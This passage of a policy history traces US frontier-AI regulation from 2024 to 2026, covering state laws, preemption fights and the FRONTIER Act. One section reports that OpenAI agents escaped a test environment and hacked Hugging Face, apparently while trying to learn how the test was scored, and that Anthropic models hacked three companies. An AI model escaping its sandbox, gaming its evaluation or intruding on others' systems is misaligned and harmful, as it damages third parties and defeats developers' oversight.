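Anthropic had stopped asking for tests that a model must pass, but it still wanted compulsory rules. In October 2024, a month after the veto, it published a case for "targeted regulation" and urged governments to act within 18 months. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish their safety policies and risk evaluation results, and governments would have a way to check that these were accurate. The company preferred a federal law but thought the states might have to act if Congress was too slow.

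Anthropic also responded to the White House consultation to which Lehane had written, asking for more federal capacity to test models for national security risks and for tighter export controls on chips. It did not ask for relief from state laws. Both companies wanted the government to test models, but they differed over what should happen in the states while Congress did nothing, a question that Congress made urgent within weeks.

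### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Three days after Altman's hearing, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of a large budget bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

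Altman had asked for a single light-touch federal framework, so the House was offering only half of what he wanted. At the hearing, Cruz had asked the witnesses about "a 10-year learning period" for state regulation. Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but that one federal approach sounded great.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

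Republicans put the ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill because the Senate could pass that bill through reconciliation, which can't be filibustered. Reconciliation covers only budget matters, so Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under his version, a state would have had to leave AI unregulated to receive a share of $500 million in new funding.

Amodei criticized the ten-year ban in the New York Times in June as too blunt for a technology that was changing so quickly. He proposed a federal requirement that frontier developers disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban.

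The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked Altman in 2023 how musicians such as Garth Brooks would be paid. Her state had since passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later because she thought it did not protect children or people's likenesses well enough. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

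The margin exaggerates the opposition. Several Republicans had been ready to accept the five-year version, and once Blackburn withdrew, its supporters had nothing to gain by continuing to back it. But the episode suggests which AI measures could attract votes. Governors, attorneys general, children's advocates and musicians all had laws they wanted to protect, and they defeated a provision that the Republican leadership supported. Nobody had assembled a similar coalition for frontier safety in 2023 or 2024.

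Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. House Republican leaders considered adding a version to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

### The executive order and the political committees

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws he considered excessive. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. States with listed laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would set a uniform national policy without overriding state child-safety laws.

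An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade judges that a particular state law unconstitutionally interfered with interstate trade or conflicted with an existing federal law. Congress had passed no frontier safety law that a state law could conflict with, so Lehane's footnote in March had been right. The order could still make state legislators hesitate, especially in states that needed the broadband money.

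By then the industry was also preparing to spend on elections. Leading the Future opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and supported one national framework in place of state rules. It was a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture firm a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees that summer and autumn, and concentrated on state elections.

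In November two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million the following February. After these committees formed, a legislator considering a safety bill had to reckon with a well-funded campaign against it. They cannot explain why Congress passed nothing in 2023 or 2024, because none of them existed then.

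### What the states passed

In June 2025, Newsom's advisers recommended that developers disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his bill along those lines as SB 53. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a testing agreement with the federal government or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

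The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they reduce that risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

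SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 carried no set penalty. But the company still writes the framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, a standard that every licensing proposal had struggled to define. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the class. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for a first offence of up to a tenth of the computing cost of training the model, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

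New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, days after Trump's order, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. Illinois went further in one respect with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and will require developers to hire independent auditors.

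| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, with later amendments | July 2026 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Information about catastrophic-risk evaluations |
| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours | Report |
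| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Official permission before release | No | No | No |

The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. These duties take effect in January 2027. Officials in all three states can learn that a model is dangerous and can sue a developer for hiding the danger or ignoring its own rules, but none of the laws lets them withhold permission for the model.

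In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) now supported all three laws, including SB 315, which the governor had not yet signed. It said the states were converging on common standards that could lead to a federal framework. It still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. It wanted that framework to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) to evaluate the most capable models. This was a firmer request than the voluntary partnership of March 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI would go further and call for mandatory national rules. The company did not ask for the center to have the power to block a release. When the administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra that summer, Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that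 the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

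## Incidents, a second call for rules and the bills of 2026

The executives' 2023 warnings were about systems that nobody had built yet. By the summer of 2026, the White House was asking companies to hold back finished models, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers. Members of both parties responded with bills, but by early December none had imposed a safety duty on frontier developers.

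### An order and a draft bill

The Trump administration briefly considered a licensing requirement. The advocacy group Encode cited press reports that the White House was weighing an executive order requiring government testing and approval before companies could release a model. Officials were then meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A preview version had identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source programs in one month, according to Lau and colleagues. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said on Fox Business that the order might let companies release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug." Gary Marcus had made the same comparison to the Senate in 2023.

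The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It asked frontier developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and told several agencies to devise classified tests. Amodei responded that third-party testing should be mandatory and that governments should be able to block high-risk releases. The dangers he named were cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI. Anthropic had asked mainly for disclosure for two years, but Amodei was now returning to roughly what he had told senators in July 2023.

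Two days after the order, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered subjects from classroom lessons to mass layoffs, but its main provisions concerned frontier models. The heaviest duties fell on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, with $300 million over three years.

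In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. They could still have regulated how people use AI. This limit was far narrower than the ten-year ban the Senate rejected in 2025. It would have expired after three years, as would the audit and transparency duties, unless Congress renewed them. But the line between development and use is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) gave the example of a chatbot law that protects the public but requires a company to change how it trains its model.

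The bargain angered people who wanted safety rules. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a story carried by ArcaMax that it turned the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling", which would stop states from adding stricter rules. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against such a ban. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. The clause most likely to win Republican votes was therefore losing the bill the support of groups that wanted most of the rest of it.

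### Approval by telephone

In mid-June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. The head of Amazon had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had first asked Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily, but he refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process had to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power two weeks earlier, but the one used against Anthropic had no published standard.

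Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely four days later. At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners for about two weeks. When OpenAI released them generally, a White House official said the administration had not given a "green light", because "no such permission is required or granted", according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

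That was legally true, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products had good reason to ask first, and it could not look up what it had to prove. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself." Trahan argued that only Congress could set a lasting standard. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models, like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

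### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, able to use software tools and act without step-by-step instructions. They escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had done it and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test.

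METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the case for OpenAI and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that it and a partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

These July attacks happened before release, and one of the models OpenAI was testing was an internal prototype. A regulator that only licensed releases would not yet have had an application to examine. Altman's 2023 testimony was inconsistent about whether the requirements would apply before training or before release. The attacks were a strong argument for rules on what developers do inside their laboratories.

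Within two weeks, Congress had three new bills on frontier models. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one in the Senate on 21 July to set up a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act and a bill on emergency shutdowns followed on 23 July. Most of the FRONTIER Act's ideas had been public since June, so the attacks did not prompt the bill, but they gave its supporters a better argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said that an AI system escaping its developer's tests was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

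More than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for the option to "buy time" if a pause became necessary, but did not ask for a pause itself.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety parts of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous 36 months.

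| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report on each new model. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework. Pay for a yearly independent audit. Register with the government. Report regularly on the risks of internal use |
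| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the safeguards are good enough |

Spending matters because a laboratory can be dangerous before it is profitable. A start-up that had raised and spent $2 billion but earned $100 million would have been exempt from the June draft's main duties, but the FRONTIER Act would cover it. Breaking the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

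The bill would require a large developer to file a registration statement each year in order to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement would cover information such as ownership and contact details, and officials could not reject it because a model is dangerous. Obernolte and Trahan chose registration from the "licensing or registration requirements" that Altman had suggested to Congress in his 2023 written testimony.

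The only licences in the bill are for the verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after examining their independence, staff and proposed methods, and could revoke a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete. The developer would pay the verifier, which would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would prevent a company from hiding a bad report from the government, but a verifier that depends on a few very rich customers may still hesitate to write one. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, so they would risk less by being lenient.

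Unlike the earlier licensing plans, Obernolte and Trahan's bill sets a standard for acceptable safeguards. A very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out an attack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control.

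This standard could be quite permissive. Suppose a model produces $50 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. Neither figure comes from the bill. The two sides balance when

annual probability of catastrophe × $1 trillion = $50 billion,

that is, at 5 per cent. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, which no nuclear regulator would accept. And because nobody can measure that probability well, another verifier might put it at 0.01 or 20 per cent. The Under Secretary could narrow the range by rejecting verifiers with weak methods, but would have to do so without knowing the right answer either.

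A poor assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. Later regulations under the bill would determine when corrections become mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

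The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90, so a model could stay suspended for up to

45 + 90 = 135 days

before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

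Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary use this power without expecting a disaster soon, even though the word "imminent" suggests that it is for extreme emergencies. The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so finding that a material risk of disaster exists now would be enough. A judge might read the text more narrowly, and the first court case would probably determine how broad the power is.

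The bill would also bar the rest of the government, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat what Commerce did to Anthropic would have to use the new procedure or cite a lesser danger. For a developer, that protection may offset the burden of the new power over it.

The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, which favours companies over time. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that such a figure could go up or down. A small laboratory that built a model with a dangerous ability using less computation would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

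The other is preemption. The text introduced in July would permanently bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and apply general laws. The clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave the bill a three-year limit on preemption, but that limit was in the June draft, whose clause was broader in subject.

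ARI titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called the situation "a four-alarm fire." He said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted one that could pass in that Congress.

### The companies ask again

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for a framework based on what models can do, covering only the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. It would include common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity standards and incident reports. He also asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and said the company expected to support any bill that materially raised safety standards, even an imperfect one.

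Eighteen months earlier he had asked the White House for a "purely voluntary" partnership and relief from state laws. Now he wrote that the states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and endorsed four more California bills, including ones on AI auditors and screening synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He still preferred that Congress require technical assessments, so that one set of standards applied nationwide.

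Lehane said the need was urgent because OpenAI's latest research showed that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. This raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable versions of themselves. He said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. He wanted governments to agree on safety standards for when development "should slow or stop".

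Lehane did not ask for a licence or name an authority that could order a company to stop. OpenAI promised to halt its own work if the risk became unacceptable, which leaves the decision with the company. His proposal was therefore weaker than Altman's proposal of 2023 and Amodei's of that June, though much stronger than what OpenAI had sought in 2025.

Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one it could do alone. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown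 was unnecessary.

The two calls had different aims. Lehane wanted Congress to set compulsory standards, whereas Amodei's essay was mainly about the pace of AI development. A politician who thought a slowdown would help China could reject Amodei's argument and still support audits. The replies from Washington mostly treated the two calls as one.

### Replies from Johnson, Trump and the Senate

Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, said that the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters on 15 September, as Roll Call reported. He said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act contains no moratorium, and most of its duties involve writing, publishing and checking things. Johnson's argument is strongest against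 the bill's emergency orders.

His suggestion that companies simply slow down also ignores why they had asked for help. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, and rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law. In July members of both parties had introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models, which is a much smaller step than agreeing on how fast to develop them.

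Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls partly support that last claim, because they show that a president can stop the sale of a model when he wants to. But they do not require developers to test anything or report accidents to him.

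Senate Republicans were less dismissive but made no promises. John Thune, the majority leader, was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar and said he would see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote in that session. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed that the danger was a hoax, but wanted industry to design the rules first and Congress to codify some of them later. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, and wanted independent testing.

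On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and take up AI safeguards, Saxena reported. One signatory, Sam Liccardo of California, said that the large developers and the safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them. Jeffries, the Democratic leader, pointed to Trahan's bill as his party's work on AI, although some Democrats disliked the bill because of its preemption clause.

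Trump settled on the option Johnson had described. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee. Trump described this as self-policing, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

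The accord went further than the Biden commitments of 2023, which included no outside auditor, but a company that disregards its auditor's findings risks only embarrassment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would decide who was fit to verify the largest developers and could punish a developer that withheld records.

### Five proposals compared

By September, Congress had several bills that differed mainly in how far they would let the government intervene. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, had introduced a different bill in September 2025 that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess dangers including loss of control. The original version would have required developers to take part and barred any that refused from releasing their systems. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally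 and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Stuart Russell had asked the Senate for a compulsory kill switch in 2023. A kill switch, like a recall, would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

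| Proposal | Who tests | What is disclosed | Can the government refuse a release or order a shutdown? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers, to an agency's standards, with independent audits | Left to experts to draft | Yes. An agency could refuse or withdraw a licence | Senate testimony |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Federal evaluators and independent assessors | Serious incidents, including notice to organisations that a model has broken into | Neither asked for in its June agenda nor in Lehane's September statement | Company proposal |
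| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with outside auditors and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | Safety frameworks, model reports and redacted audits to the public. Incidents to the Commerce Department | No refusal in advance. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to two House committees |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Information that the department needs for its tests | A developer that refuses to take part cannot release. A bad result alone does not block a release | Introduced in the Senate |
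| Lieu–Moran bill | No testing duty in Roll Call's or Crowell & Moring's summaries | No disclosure duty in the same summaries | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in the House |

Altman's 2023 scheme would have let an official reject a model because its developer had failed to show that it was safe, but none of the three bills would. The FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran bill would require the government to establish a danger or wait for a disaster before acting.

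Some other members wanted to go much further. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's models had arguably done the first two by the end of the summer, so they might already count as superintelligence unless a system had to meet all the criteria. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, was also preparing a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

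Others returned to Hawley's idea of letting people sue. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and Trahan had a similar bill in the House. Hugging Face would have been an obvious plaintiff under such a law, but it could have sued only after being hacked.

### The path through committee

The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved its share that summer, including a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the compulsory duties, went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action on the bill between its introduction and referral on 23 July and early September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly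 slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill directing state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the power-grid upgrades they need, a level of support the FRONTIER Act never had. Senate Democrats then blocked it. The vote was 57 to 43 in favour, three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

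The defence bill was no more likely to help. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. That version included a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon but none for private laboratories. On 29 October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties then focused on amending the bill to limit chip sales to China, and Johnson and Jeffries both supported such limits.

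### The election and the weeks after it

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters in the same election also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. The poll question combined the two subjects, so the result shows that voters cared about AI in some form but does not separate those angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

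Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost his primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. He wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify, with fines for companies that break them.

The new Democratic majorities are large but cannot pass a contested AI law alone. Senate Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override him, assuming everybody votes and no Democrat defects.

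Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act the same month. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Critics had attacked the earlier version for overriding stricter state laws as well. She also wanted to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. One of his main arguments for the bill had been that it would set a uniform national standard, and under her version developers would still face different rules in different states. The changes could win back Democrats, but she still needed Republican votes in the Senate.

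Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee from January. That would put the FRONTIER Act's main committee under Trahan's party. In November, more than two dozen House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor.

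The Democrats had not settled whether to create a committee for AI. A single committee could study the whole subject, which Obernolte and Trahan had needed to divide among eight. Select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the standing committees keep control of the bills. Some incoming chairs still lobbied against a select committee. Representative Nanette Barragán said on 1 December that House Democrats were still weighing the idea (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). The same day Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer, who had held AI forums through the autumn of 2023, had not said whether he supported a committee.

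That week the outgoing Congress questioned Huang about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. It also passed a major bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and other projects, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Fresh off reelection, Jeff Hurd wants results for district, answers from Nvidia* (2026). Senators had introduced the permitting bill in September, two months after the FRONTIER Act.

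## Explanations for the missing law, tested on comparable cases

Five explanations for the missing law come up most often. Each fits the history of the AI bills, so choosing among them requires evidence from other bills. Congress considered other technology bills in the same years, often with the same companies lobbying, and some became law.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
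| Congress rarely legislates on technology, whatever the subject | It regulated other technology companies in the same period |
| The companies did not push for the rules they had asked for | An industry pushed hard for a particular law and still failed |
| Nobody could write the pass mark for a licence | Bills with clear standards failed too, or vague standards won large majorities |
| Rivalry with China outweighed the warnings | Similar bills failed where China was not an issue |
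| Voters did not yet care | Congress failed to act on something voters cared about, or acted on something they ignored |

A handful of cases cannot measure how much each reason mattered, but they can show that a reason is not enough on its own.

### Privacy, and Facebook's call for rules

In September 2018, three months after California passed its own privacy law, executives from Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Google, Twitter and the cable company Charter told the Senate Commerce Committee that they would support a federal one. A year later the heads of 51 large companies repeated the request in a letter to congressional leaders. Like OpenAI in 2025, they wanted a federal law that would override state laws. They also did not want individuals to be able to sue under it.

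Congress came closest to passing a broad privacy law in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. Amazon and Meta each spent about $20 million that year on federal lobbying across all subjects. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that the bill would weaken her state's protections and did not bring it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. She helped write another version in 2024, but House Republican leaders disliked it and the House committee cancelled its markup. Twenty-four states had consumer privacy laws by 2026, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

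Those state laws count against the idea that a missing standard stops legislation. Two dozen legislatures defined what companies may do with personal data, yet Congress still could not agree on a law. China had little to do with that failure either. The companies did lobby, but for a version that many Democrats thought worse than no law. The FRONTIER Act faced the same dispute over state laws in 2026. That dispute is not among the five explanations, but it may belong with them.

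Facebook made a broader request in 2019. On 30 March its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules in four areas: harmful content, election advertising, privacy and the freedom to move data between services. Facebook was then under federal investigation over its handling of users' data. It spent nearly $17 million on federal lobbying that year, but Congress passed no general law in any of the four areas over the next five years. In 2018 Facebook had also endorsed a bill that would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements. Neither chamber voted on it as a separate bill.

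Facebook's case is the nearest parallel to Altman's testimony, because a famous executive asked for regulation in general terms and senators welcomed it. It gives some support to the view that companies do not push for the regulation they request, since Facebook had enough money for lobbyists to make one disclosure bill a priority. But Facebook may have tried to get the bill passed and failed.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

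Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. It would give social media platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to children, such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and compulsive use. Parents who had lost children campaigned for it. Tech Oversight Project (2024), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the companies saw it as a "must-defeat" bill.

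The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act on 30 July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. National Law Review (2024) reported that Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden voted against it because they feared it could lead to censorship. A House committee then approved a different version, which left the two chambers little time after the election to reconcile the texts, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Passes Senate* (2024). The Journal's *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance* reported that by December Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. were urging Speaker Johnson to hold a vote. Johnson did not hold one, and the bill lapsed in January.

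In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It had no duty of care, and Blumenthal and Cantwell urged House members to reject it. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that the chambers also disagreed about whether to attach a clause overriding some state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version on 5 August. Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September, but Paul objected, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The two chambers have now passed different bills to protect children online, two years apart, and have never passed the same one.

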